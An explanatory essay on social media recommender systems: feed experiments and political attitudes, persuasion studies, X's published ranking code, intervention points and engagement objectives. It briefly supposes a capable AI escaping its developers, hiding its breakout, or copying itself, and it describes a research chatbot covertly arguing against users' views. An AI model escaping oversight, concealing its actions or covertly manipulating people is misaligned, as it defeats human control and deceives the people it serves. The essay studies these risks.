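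*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which consenting Facebook and Instagram users were moved to a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

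In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues kept Facebook's algorithm but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The users saw more posts from the other political side, but none of eight measures of attitude changed, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers had chosen those measures in advance, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a large average effect.

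A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had been changing Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment. They counted 63 emergency changes, which were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. These changes altered the algorithmic feed that the comparison group was using. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in an overlapping period.

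A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, the algorithmic feed would normally have stood at

59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78

so its advantage would have been about 22% instead of 40.9%. The true figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods do not match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge of election misinformation may have distorted their estimate.

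The editor-in-chief of *Science*, which had published the original paper, wrote an editorial about the dispute, and the original authors replied in a letter. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said Meta had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

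The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, but it weakens the finding about attitudes less. People on the chronological feed saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, yet their attitudes did not measurably differ. With the normal algorithm, the gap in exposure would have been smaller, so there would be even less reason to expect it to produce a difference in attitudes.

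A better reason for caution is that both Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who had used the algorithm for years. The X study also found no effect when such people switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is why the Meta studies found no effect, and they point to a 2018 experiment in which people became less polarized after leaving Facebook altogether, which removed both the ranking and the accounts they followed.

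Changing the selection of posts can also have an effect that switching to a chronological feed does not. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports a ten-day experiment on just over 1,200 people. Moving hostile political posts up or down in their feeds shifted polarization by an amount that had previously taken at least three years.

### What experiments on individuals miss

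All these experiments compare people in the same society. If a ranking algorithm changes that society, it affects everyone in the study, including the people whose own feeds it does not rank. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta research. Ranking may shape attitudes indirectly by changing what people post, an example of what economists call a general equilibrium effect.

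Someone who uses a chronological feed still reads posts written to suit the algorithm, and still talks to friends who spend the evening on the algorithmic feed. A newspaper that loses readers because the algorithm shows fewer of its articles may dismiss reporters or write angrier headlines, and people who have never opened the app will read those headlines too. If candidates learn that insults reach more people, all voters will have ruder candidates to choose from.

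Suppose a feed makes the whole country 5 points more hostile through its effects on politicians and the press, and makes its own users another 1 point more hostile. An experiment that takes a few thousand people off the feed will measure an effect of 1 point, although the feed has raised its users' hostility by 6 points.

Such indirect effects can also offset direct ones. If the algorithm gives one party an advantage, the other can hire people who understand the algorithm, and the advantage may shrink. An experiment on individuals would then overstate the long-run effect. Researchers could instead compare whole countries that got an algorithm at different times, but there are few countries, and they differ in many other ways.

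Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, work out in theory when errors would feed on themselves across a whole society. Their model follows two quantities, the average error in what people believe (*e*) and the error in what AI systems tell them (*q*). "AI" here includes recommenders as well as chatbots and search engines. Ignoring any filtering by regulators, the averages change roughly like this from one period to the next:

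next e = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × e + μ × q]

next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α says how strongly errors grow as people and platforms pass them on. Checking and forgetting remove a share δ of the errors in each period. The AI retrains partly on what people now believe, and γ is the weight it keeps on its older data. A little algebra shows that errors die out only if

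(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ] < 1

Suppose people get 30% of their information from AI and checking removes 10% of errors each period. With α = 1.1, the left side is 0.9 × (0.77 + 0.3) = 0.963, and errors slowly disappear. With α = 1.2, the left side is 1.026, and errors grow without anyone intending it. The retraining weight γ does not appear in the condition, so slower retraining would delay the growth but not prevent it.

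The paper has no data on where real platforms fall, and its equations hold only while beliefs are close to the truth. But the equations show how a modest change in amplification could have a large effect once it applies to everybody. Moving a few thousand volunteers to another feed leaves the country's α almost unchanged, so an experiment on individuals could not reveal whether society was near the threshold.

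### Slow influence and open persuasion

Recommenders influence people gradually and mostly without telling them. Chatbots allow a direct test of how well this works compared with open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

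Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides further evidence of how strong open persuasion can be. In experiments totalling 18,978 conversations, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length, so the advantage apparently came from producing more information faster.

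*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that this ability has had much effect outside experiments. Velez and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a chatbot cannot make anyone have a persuasive conversation with it. Few people outside an experiment ask a chatbot to change their mind about economic policy.

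A feed doesn't face this obstacle, because people open it many times a day for other reasons. It can also reach enough people to make up for a weaker effect on each. If a feed moved 200 million users by 1 point, 2 million people would change sides. Changing that many minds through open conversations, at 21 points each, would take about 9.5 million conversations.

One point may not be the right figure for a feed. The X algorithm moved an index of opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, over three times the covert chatbot's effect in eight weeks. The studies covered different subjects, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a feed could plausibly have a larger effect. The chatbot could try to persuade users only when its topic came up, while X could show political posts at every visit. The posts also came from people users could choose to follow and may have trusted more than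 software.

It's also unknown whether slow influence accumulates. A steady effect of one point every eight weeks would add up to 6.5 points in a year, but the effect could just as well level off once someone has heard the usual arguments, or fade when the subject drops out of the news.

### Do recommenders deserve as much concern as advanced AI?

The argument that they do starts from their reach. In a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to compare the world's problems by the good that work on them would do, Vendrov and Nixon estimated the harm with the same kind of arithmetic. They put the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and similar services at 2.4 billion hours a day. Dividing by 24 gives 100 million people using them at any moment, or 100 million person-years per year. They then assumed that better recommendations would make this time 1%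 better for users:

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 QALYs per year

This counts only the time people spend on the services, not any effects on sleep, friendships or politics. For the risk from advanced AI, they used an estimate of 3 billion QALYs per year from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. An annual chance of about 1% that 7.5 billion people each lose 40 years would give the same figure. By these numbers, the risk from advanced AI is 3,000 times as large.

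They also compared how much good extra work on each problem would do. They thought about 100 more people could solve a large part of the recommender problem in a few years. For AI, they used an older estimate that doubling the $10 million then spent each year would reduce the risk by about 1%, which is worth 30 million QALYs per year. By their estimate, completely solving the recommender problem would save only 1 million QALYs per year, but they said this figure could easily be a hundred times too high or too low. If the true figure were 100 million, solving a third of the problem would be worth more than the 1% reduction in AI risk, and the ranking would reverse. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

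The essay's main argument, however, was that work on recommenders would help with advanced AI. Both kinds of system have to learn what people want from imperfect signals and resist manipulation, and testing a method on a recommender with a billion users quickly shows whether it works. Vendrov and Nixon also warned that if recommenders became pleasant and trustworthy, people might trust more capable systems too soon.

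Chin and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on QALYs. Under their definition of control, recommenders can take control away from people in two ways. First, a voter who learns about the world through a selective feed may choose a candidate based on a distorted picture of it. Second, a feed that radicalizes people can replace their goals with ones that no longer serve what they ultimately want, such as a fair and peaceful society.

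Some people who worry about advanced AI also treat recommenders as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely. If feeds leave voters and politicians misinformed or hostile to each other, governments may handle pandemics, wars and AI itself worse. Even a small effect would outweigh the direct harm in Vendrov and Nixon's estimate. If feeds accounted for 0.1% of a risk equivalent to 3 billion QALYs per year, their share would be 3 million, three times the direct harm. But this argument depends on the high estimate of AI risk being right, so it gives no reason to rank recommenders above advanced AI.

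One objection is that nobody has established that recommenders cause much harm. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the evidence that Vendrov and Nixon had linked to and found it weak. Two of the four links were news articles. One paper found that phones reduce people's cognitive capacity, but email could be as much to blame as recommendations. Vendrov and Nixon agreed and added a correction. Shah also argued that without a clear problem to fix, any given change to a recommender could easily make things worse. In the Meta result, for example, moving people to a chronological feed exposed them to more untrustworthy content.

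The later experiments partly answer this objection. The X study shows that a ranking algorithm can change political opinions, and the ten-day experiment shows that one can change hostility. Neither shows that these changes lead to violence, illness or worse government, which would account for most of the QALYs lost.

Another reply is that recommenders also do good, which an estimate of harm should subtract. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024) reports one such trade-off. If a feed leaves people slightly less happy but slightly better informed, it is not obvious whether it does net harm. The estimate should also compare using the feed with what people would do instead, which for many might be using another feed.

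Chin and colleagues distinguish between levels of control, which helps in judging whether a society can recover from a harm. People can lose control at a lower level, such as over how they spend an evening, and keep it at a higher one. A country with a harmful feed still has courts, elections and engineers who can change the ranking weights. If a capable AI escaped its developers and nobody could stop it, the country might lose those too. The strongest objection is that feeds could also damage the higher level, because courts and elections depend on people knowing roughly what is going on. There is little evidence so far of damage on that scale.

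### How the two kinds of failure differ

Recommenders and contained AI differ most in their worst cases. A capable autonomous AI could in theory kill everyone, whereas no one has described a convincing way for a feed to do so by ranking posts. Recommenders could still contribute to serious harm. Amnesty International has accused Facebook's algorithms of promoting hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar before the army's attacks of 2017, which drove more than 700,000 people out of the country. The army and its supporters were spreading that hatred themselves, and nobody has measured how much the ranking added. But the case shows why an estimate based on mild effects among American volunteers could be far too low for a country on the edge of mass violence.

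A faulty ranking change in a large recommender system can affect hundreds of millions of people the same day, while a contained AI model affects only the staff who test it. If the model gets out of containment, its reach depends on what it can do, and one that can break into computers or copy itself could spread well beyond its developer's users.

The speed of a harm matters mainly because it determines how much time there is to respond. X users' opinions took weeks to shift, and effects on newspapers or political parties would take years. This gives a company many chances to correct a mistake, if it notices the mistake. An AI that attacked computer networks could do its damage in hours, which leaves little time to respond.

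A breakout is easier to detect than a bad feed because it can set off an alarm, at least if the AI isn't hiding it. To find extra insomnia or hostility, someone has to compare people who used the feed with similar people who didn't, and the company may be changing the feed during the study. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms in advance the way academics register experiments, and the exact timing of most of the 63 emergency changes is still not public.

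Some of the harm that feeds do to individuals is reversible. Most users who sleep badly because of a feed will recover, but if a teenager dies because of one, that loss is permanent. Society as a whole can usually repair the damage, though slowly and with effort, because the people needed to repair it are still alive. They might not survive the worst failure of an autonomous AI, so the damage to society could be permanent too.

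## Finding the points where a recommender can be changed or stopped

To correct a harmful feed, a company's staff have to know what they can change. An intervention point is a place in the system, the company or the law where someone can change what users see. A large recommender has many of them, and an engineer who works on one part may not know about the rest. Staff can find them by following individual posts:

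1. Choose a post that appeared in someone's feed and a similar one that didn't.
2. Work backwards from the screen and list every step that could have added, removed or moved either post.
3. For each step, find out who has permission to change it, which may include people who have no need to.
4. Measure how long a change takes to show up in the feed, including any wait for retraining or an app update.
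5. Look for ways in which posts can bypass the step.
6. Make a small change and check that the feed responds as expected.

Bypasses are easy to miss. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X has two sets of rules for deciding whether a post may appear at all, and that 26 of the checks don't apply if the reader follows the author. X does this because a spam detector tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and losing a stranger's post matters less to readers than losing one from an account they chose to follow. But an engineer who added a rule to those 26 checks would be wrong to assume that it covered the whole feed.

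If the company publishes its code, outsiders can do some of this tracing, but they can't make test changes or see who has permission to change what.

### Eleven places to act

The table follows the path from the pool of posts to the final ranking, then lists ways to act from outside that path. The times are rough estimates and don't include the time needed to decide what to do.

| Where | Who can act | How fast | How precisely | Who would notice | Can they undo it? |
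|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible items | The company, or lawmakers who ban some content | Minutes to hours | One post or a whole category | The author, from lost views | Yes, but the post may be stale by then |
| Signals collected | The company; users and phone makers can refuse access | Days to months | A whole type of data | Few people | Yes, except for the gap in the data |
| Training data | Machine learning staff | At the next retraining | Poorly, because the effect spreads to similar posts | Almost nobody | Only by retraining again |
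| Ranking model | Machine learning staff | Months to build, minutes to swap | Poorly, because every prediction may change | Users, if the feed feels different | Yes, if the company kept the old model |
| Ranking weights | A few engineers and managers | Minutes to hours | One type of reaction, across all posts | Outsiders, if the company publishes them | Yes |
| Filters and diversity rules after ranking | Engineers and policy staff | Minutes to hours | A post, an author or a topic | The author, from lost views | Yes |
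| Manual boosts | Anyone with access to the tool | Minutes | One post | Almost nobody, unless the post has a label | The boost stops, but the views and new followers remain |
| Interface features such as autoplay | Designers and engineers | Hours to weeks | Everyone's app, whatever the post | Every user | Yes |
| User settings | Each user | At the next refresh | One person's feed | That user | Yes |
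| Launch decisions | Managers | At once, before a launch | A whole planned change | Staff | Yes, by launching later |
| Software and infrastructure outside the company | Makers of browser extensions, app stores, hosting firms, governments | Hours to days | One post with an extension, the whole service with a shutdown | Everyone, in a shutdown | Yes, though some users may not return |

Some of these points affect each other. Autoplay is a design feature that starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and it also changes what the ranking model learns. With autoplay on, a video that ran to the end may have played to someone who had put the phone down. Turning autoplay off would reduce viewing time and make the remaining viewing data a better guide to what people chose to watch.

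Some user settings control the feed more strictly than others. On X, muting a keyword removes every post that contains it before ranking starts. Tapping "not interested" only gives the model evidence about the user's taste, and a post on the same subject can still appear if the model predicts enough likes and replies.

Changing a feed with outside software can be far less drastic than removing an app from the stores. In the ten-day experiment on hostile political posts, the researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. Such an extension affects only people who install it, and it can't easily reorder a feed inside a phone app.

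### Early changes and late ones

Suppose a company wants fewer quarrels in its feed. It could intervene at the training stage by leaving angry replies out of the data. The retrained model would then predict fewer replies to provocative posts, including kinds that nobody had thought to write a rule about. But the company would have to wait for the retraining. The model might also predict fewer replies to lively, friendly arguments, and nobody could list in advance which posts would rank lower as a result.

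It could instead act late, with a filter on the ranked posts. That could start working the same day and leave friendly arguments alone, but the model would go on ranking quarrels highly. X picks 50 posts for its final checks and shows 35. Suppose 30 of the 50 are quarrels, spread evenly through the ranking. Without a new filter, the 35 posts on the screen would include 21 quarrels:

35 × 30/50 = 21

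Adding a filter that catches half of the quarrels removes 15 of the 50 posts and leaves 35, of which 15 are quarrels. The number of quarrels on the screen falls by only 29%, from 21 to 15, because the posts that fill the gaps come from the same ranking.

A high enough score from the model can also overcome a demotion. X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, so the post needs a score only a third higher to outrank one from a followed account. A much smaller multiplier would work almost like a ban. X's code includes an optional multiplier of 0.00001 for unfollowed accounts' posts in the feeds of brand-new users, but it is off by default. If it were on, those posts would need scores 100,000 times as high as those from followed accounts to outrank them.

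Removing a post from the eligible pool is an early intervention, but it takes effect quickly, and the model can't outweigh it because the model never scores the post. Changes to the signals, the training data or the model itself are slower because they work through learning. Ranking weights are applied late in each request and affect every post, so changing them has a fast, broad effect. In an emergency, a company would sensibly block the worst posts first, then correct the training data so that the model stops ranking similar ones highly, and remove the block once the new model is running.

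### Manual boosts

Some companies let staff push a chosen post to a large audience regardless of what the ranking model predicts. In January 2023, Emily Baker-White of Forbes reported in *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* that TikTok and its owner ByteDance called this "heating". She drew on internal documents and accounts from current and former employees. Staff could select a video and have the system deliver a certain number of views. TikTok had used heating to court influencers and brands, who saw the view counts but not the reason for them.

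One internal document put heated videos at around 1% to 2% of all daily video views. TikTok replied that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in users' feeds, and that only a few people in the United States could approve promotions there. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one counts views and the other counts videos, and they may cover different countries. If both applied to the same feed, a heated video would get at least 500 times as many views as an average one:

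1% / 0.002% = 500

Employees also heated their own accounts and those of people close to them, against company policy. One such incident brought an account more than 3 million views. Heating is as fast and precise as any control in the table, which also makes it easy to misuse. A heated video just looked popular, whereas changing the ranking weights to help a friend would alter everyone's feed, and colleagues would probably notice.

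The effects can also outlast the boost, because people who see the video may follow the account and their reactions become training data. A company can reduce misuse by requiring a second person's approval, logging each boost and labelling boosted posts as it labels advertisements. These measures would probably stop an employee who wanted to promote a partner's account, but they're weaker against an owner who can overrule the staff. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that critics have accused Elon Musk, X's owner, of raising his own reach and that of accounts close to him or his views.

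X's May 2026 code also contains a way to bypass the ranking. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras describes a "push-to-home" source that puts a specified post at the very top. The name suggests that it serves people who tap a push notification, so it is probably harmless. Anyone mapping the system from inside should still find out who can choose the post.

### What X published

X's code releases in 2026 let outsiders see part of how its recommender works. On January 10, Musk promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). X published the code on January 20. It released a major update on May 15, almost four months later, and another on August 13.

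The January release covered the middle of the map well. It named the two sources of posts (followed accounts and retrieval) and gave the scoring formula. It also included the design of the transformer that predicted 15 reactions to each post. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. The release listed ten filters applied before ranking and two applied after it. The May update added sources for advertisements, topics, account suggestions and prompts. By then the transformer predicted 19 reactions, and *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026) lists 15 filters.

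The missing parts changed from one release to the next.

| Part | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Small demonstration model | Live model withheld |
| Data | Training data withheld | 537,000 sports posts for a demonstration | Method for building users' histories withheld |
| Advertising | Missing | Code for placing advertisements | Auction withheld |
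| Software that judges posts' content | Missing | Code without the prompts | Prompts and rule-breaking predictors withheld |

In January, X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its 2023 release had revealed more about them. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* criticized the 2023 code for lacking key parameters, but a former Facebook data scientist found the main weights in an accompanying file. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75.

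A formula without its numbers may say very little. The May code included this rule for posts by an author who already has *n* higher-ranked posts in the batch:

multiplier = (1 − floor) × decayⁿ + floor

In May, nobody outside X could tell how strict the rule was. With a floor of 0.8 and a decay of 0.9, an author's second post would keep 98% of its score, and hardly anyone would notice the rule. With the August code's floor of 0.25 and decay of 0.5, the second post keeps 62.5%, and one author can't easily fill the feed.

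The demonstration model has a similar limit. X released it in May as a download of about 3 gigabytes, with a program that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish. Anyone can use it to see how the stages fit together, but its rankings come from a smaller model than the live one. Outsiders also could not run the whole feed, because the program that assembles it did not compile. Aras counted 18 references, in 16 files, to a module that X had not included.

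The August release was about 10 to 15 times as large as the earlier one. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous list of what X still withheld, includes the numbers in the live ranking model, some of the visibility rules and several severity thresholds, which X had replaced with 9.99. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Business Standard reports that X did this because it feared spammers would use them to avoid detection.

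Outsiders can now run the rules that act on a label, but not the systems that attach many of the labels. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, was therefore only partly right when he said that anyone could now run the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts. An outsider can check that X drops a post labelled as spam, but not why X labelled it as spam. A new page called "Under the Hood" partly addresses this by showing users the labels on their own posts and accounts. X first offered the page to a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month.

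### From written rules to learned ones

In the 2023 system, engineers wrote hundreds of features, which are inputs calculated by a rule that someone chose. One estimated how likely two users were to interact, and another sorted accounts into communities. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* compares this system with the May code, using the age of posts as an example. The 2023 system explicitly boosted recent posts. The new one gives the model each post's age, in one-hour steps up to about 80 hours, and the model learns from behaviour how much age matters to each reader.

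In 2023, X's engineers could make the feed show fresher news by finding the boost for recent posts in the code and raising it. Now they would have to retrain the model on different data or add a rule that runs after it. The learned ranking may well suit readers better, since some people like older posts, but no line of code contains X's policy on freshness. According to Social Media Today, Musk said the ranking had been "purely AI" since November 2025. The European Commission began investigating the switch in January 2026.

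The trained model can contain a preference for particular accounts in the same way. X's model converts each author's ID into learned numbers. If an author's posts attract many replies, training adjusts those numbers so that the model predicts more replies to that author. The author's posts then rank higher in people's feeds, even though no rule names the author. Someone reading the code can see that this could happen, but would need the trained model to find out which authors benefit.

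Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, thinks the January code revealed less than the old code did. He says earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts and included measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. He argues that any such bias is now in the trained model, which has learned to favour posts with many reactions. Right-wing and populist accounts, he says, get a disproportionate share of reactions by provoking people, so Musk would no longer need to tell programmers to build in his views.

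Wiedemann is right about where a bias would now be, but he gives no measurement showing that the new model has one. He may also overstate what the old code revealed about Musk. The comparison of the two systems describes a tag in the 2023 code that recorded, for performance statistics, whether Musk had written a post. Such a tag shows that the company was tracking how his posts performed, which is suspicious, but it doesn't raise a post's score.

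The old ranking was also less readable than some accounts suggest, because it already relied on a trained model's predictions for its central step. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 formula describes predicted probabilities, as in the new system, although Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the previous system calculated scores from the actual numbers of likes, shares and replies. Gauthier and colleagues compared users in a 2023 experiment and found that the algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Nobody had managed to work this out from the published code.

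X has meanwhile been writing new rules, mostly ones that act after the model has made its predictions. One gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other. Another, called "negativity", is in the December release, but Mick found it switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. People can read, change or remove a rule like this without understanding the model. But the rule is crude, because people repost emergency warnings and missing-person notices without liking them, so it could cut the scores of those posts too.

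### The case for publishing

Musk defended the January release by saying the algorithm was "dumb" but "at least you can see us struggle to make it better". He added that no other social media company did this, and Engadget agrees that X is the only major network to have published parts of its recommender. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X said in August it wanted people to be able to work out for themselves whether it was limiting their reach, whether the system was fair and why they saw particular posts. Developers can propose changes to the code, which X's engineers may accept.

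John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected in February that a "redacted" release creates the impression that outsiders can audit the system when they can't. He also thought even X's own engineers were coming to understand less about how the system works, as more of the decisions moved into neural networks. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the rest of the code.

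The August release partly addressed this. With the weights public, readers could show that the claim about one report cancelling 468 likes was wrong, and they can now see when X changes a weight. They still can't test the live model for bias, so Foroughifar's objection still applies.

X's record also gives outsiders reason to check whether it keeps publishing. The company promised to keep the 2023 code up to date but didn't, apart from an early change to the file of weights. It also missed the four-week schedule in the spring of 2026. It has done better since August, and by early December Mick was reading new releases about once a week.

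Even frequent releases don't prove that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to publish the company's entire code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matched the running system. Before the August release, outside researchers trained and ran X's ranking system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That shows the published code works, but to show that it produces the live feed, reviewers would need access to X's servers, current settings and trained model, and would have to repeat the check whenever X changed any of them.

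## Choosing what the ranking rewards

A company has the most control over its recommender through the objective, the quantity by which the system ranks posts. On X, this is the weighted sum of predicted reactions. Changing the objective affects every post in every feed, while a filter affects only the posts it catches. Over time, the change also affects what creators write and what the next model learns.

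Two imaginary posts show how much can depend on one weight.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50:

A: 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25

B: 0.06 + 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.41

Post B goes first, although readers are three times as likely to report it. If the company cuts the reply weight to 2, the order reverses:

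A: 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.09

B: 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.01

With the same posts and predictions, the order flips at a reply weight of about 4.7. The company could also rank A first by keeping the reply weight at 10 and raising the report penalty from 50 to more than 130, but that would push down every post that people tend to report, including ones that political opponents report out of spite.

Weights can only act on things the model predicts. A company that wants to reward something other than engagement has to estimate it for each post and add it to the sum:

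score = engagement terms + w₁ × P(reader says the post was worth seeing) + w₂ × quality + w₃ × approval across opposed groups

The difficulties lie in measuring the new terms and in deciding how much engagement to give up for them.

### Engagement

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains why platforms funded by advertising rank by engagement. These platforms want to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too vague for choosing between two posts. Predicted clicks and replies give each post a number. Every visit also produces new data at no extra cost, without users filling in a form.

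This arguably serves users too. Economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people sometimes tell researchers what they think they want to hear. If someone says they want documentaries but watches football every night, football may be the better recommendation.

But engagement covers reactions that mean very different things. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the study of 715 American X users. It compared how users ranked 19 basic values by importance, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, while the values that the algorithm amplified scored −0.15.

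The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not, scoring −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. A company could therefore keep ranking by engagement and still bring the ranking closer to its users' values by moving weight from replies to likes and reposts. But these scores rest on only 961 reactions from 149 people, so a company should test the idea before relying on it.

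In 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice meant giving more weight to comments and shares than to passive reading and watching. The company said this would improve people's time on Facebook, even if they spent less of it there. Citing leaked documents, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares.

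*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) interprets the Facebook change as an increase in both the reward for active engagement and the degree of personalization. In the paper's model, readers click on one article in a ranked list and may then "highlight" it, which represents liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus. People with extreme views highlight more often than moderates, so the bonus can favour the extremes.

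Suppose 80 moderates click on one article and 20 people with extreme views click on another. Without a bonus, the moderates' article leads by 80 to 20. Now suppose that 5% of the moderates and 30% of the others highlight what they read, and that a highlight adds 100:

moderates' article: 80 + 4 × 100 = 480

the other article: 20 + 6 × 100 = 620

The minority's article moves to the top, where moderates see it and start clicking on it too. The researchers first used volunteers to estimate how people click and highlight, then gave other volunteers lists that changed with each reader's choices. A strong highlight bonus combined with strong personalization led people to read more extreme and more polarized news. The experiment changed both settings at once, so only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. It also measured clicks, which may or may not change what people believe.

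A larger experiment on a real network had similar results. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, the feed ranked by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the vote, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not measurably change.

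### What people say they want

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they would have picked on reflection. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

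| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred Twitter's ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. Twitter's tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the service longer. More time spent is therefore poor evidence that people like the political posts they are shown.

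Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan. It was calmer mainly because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

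When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile ones first. This small adjustment greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A platform has far more posts to choose from, and may well find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

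Platforms ask a few users about a few posts and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, because no one will answer a question about every post. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already do this, and that using the predictions in ranking can make people more likely to keep using the platform. Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because survey answers are scarce and so harder to predict than engagement.

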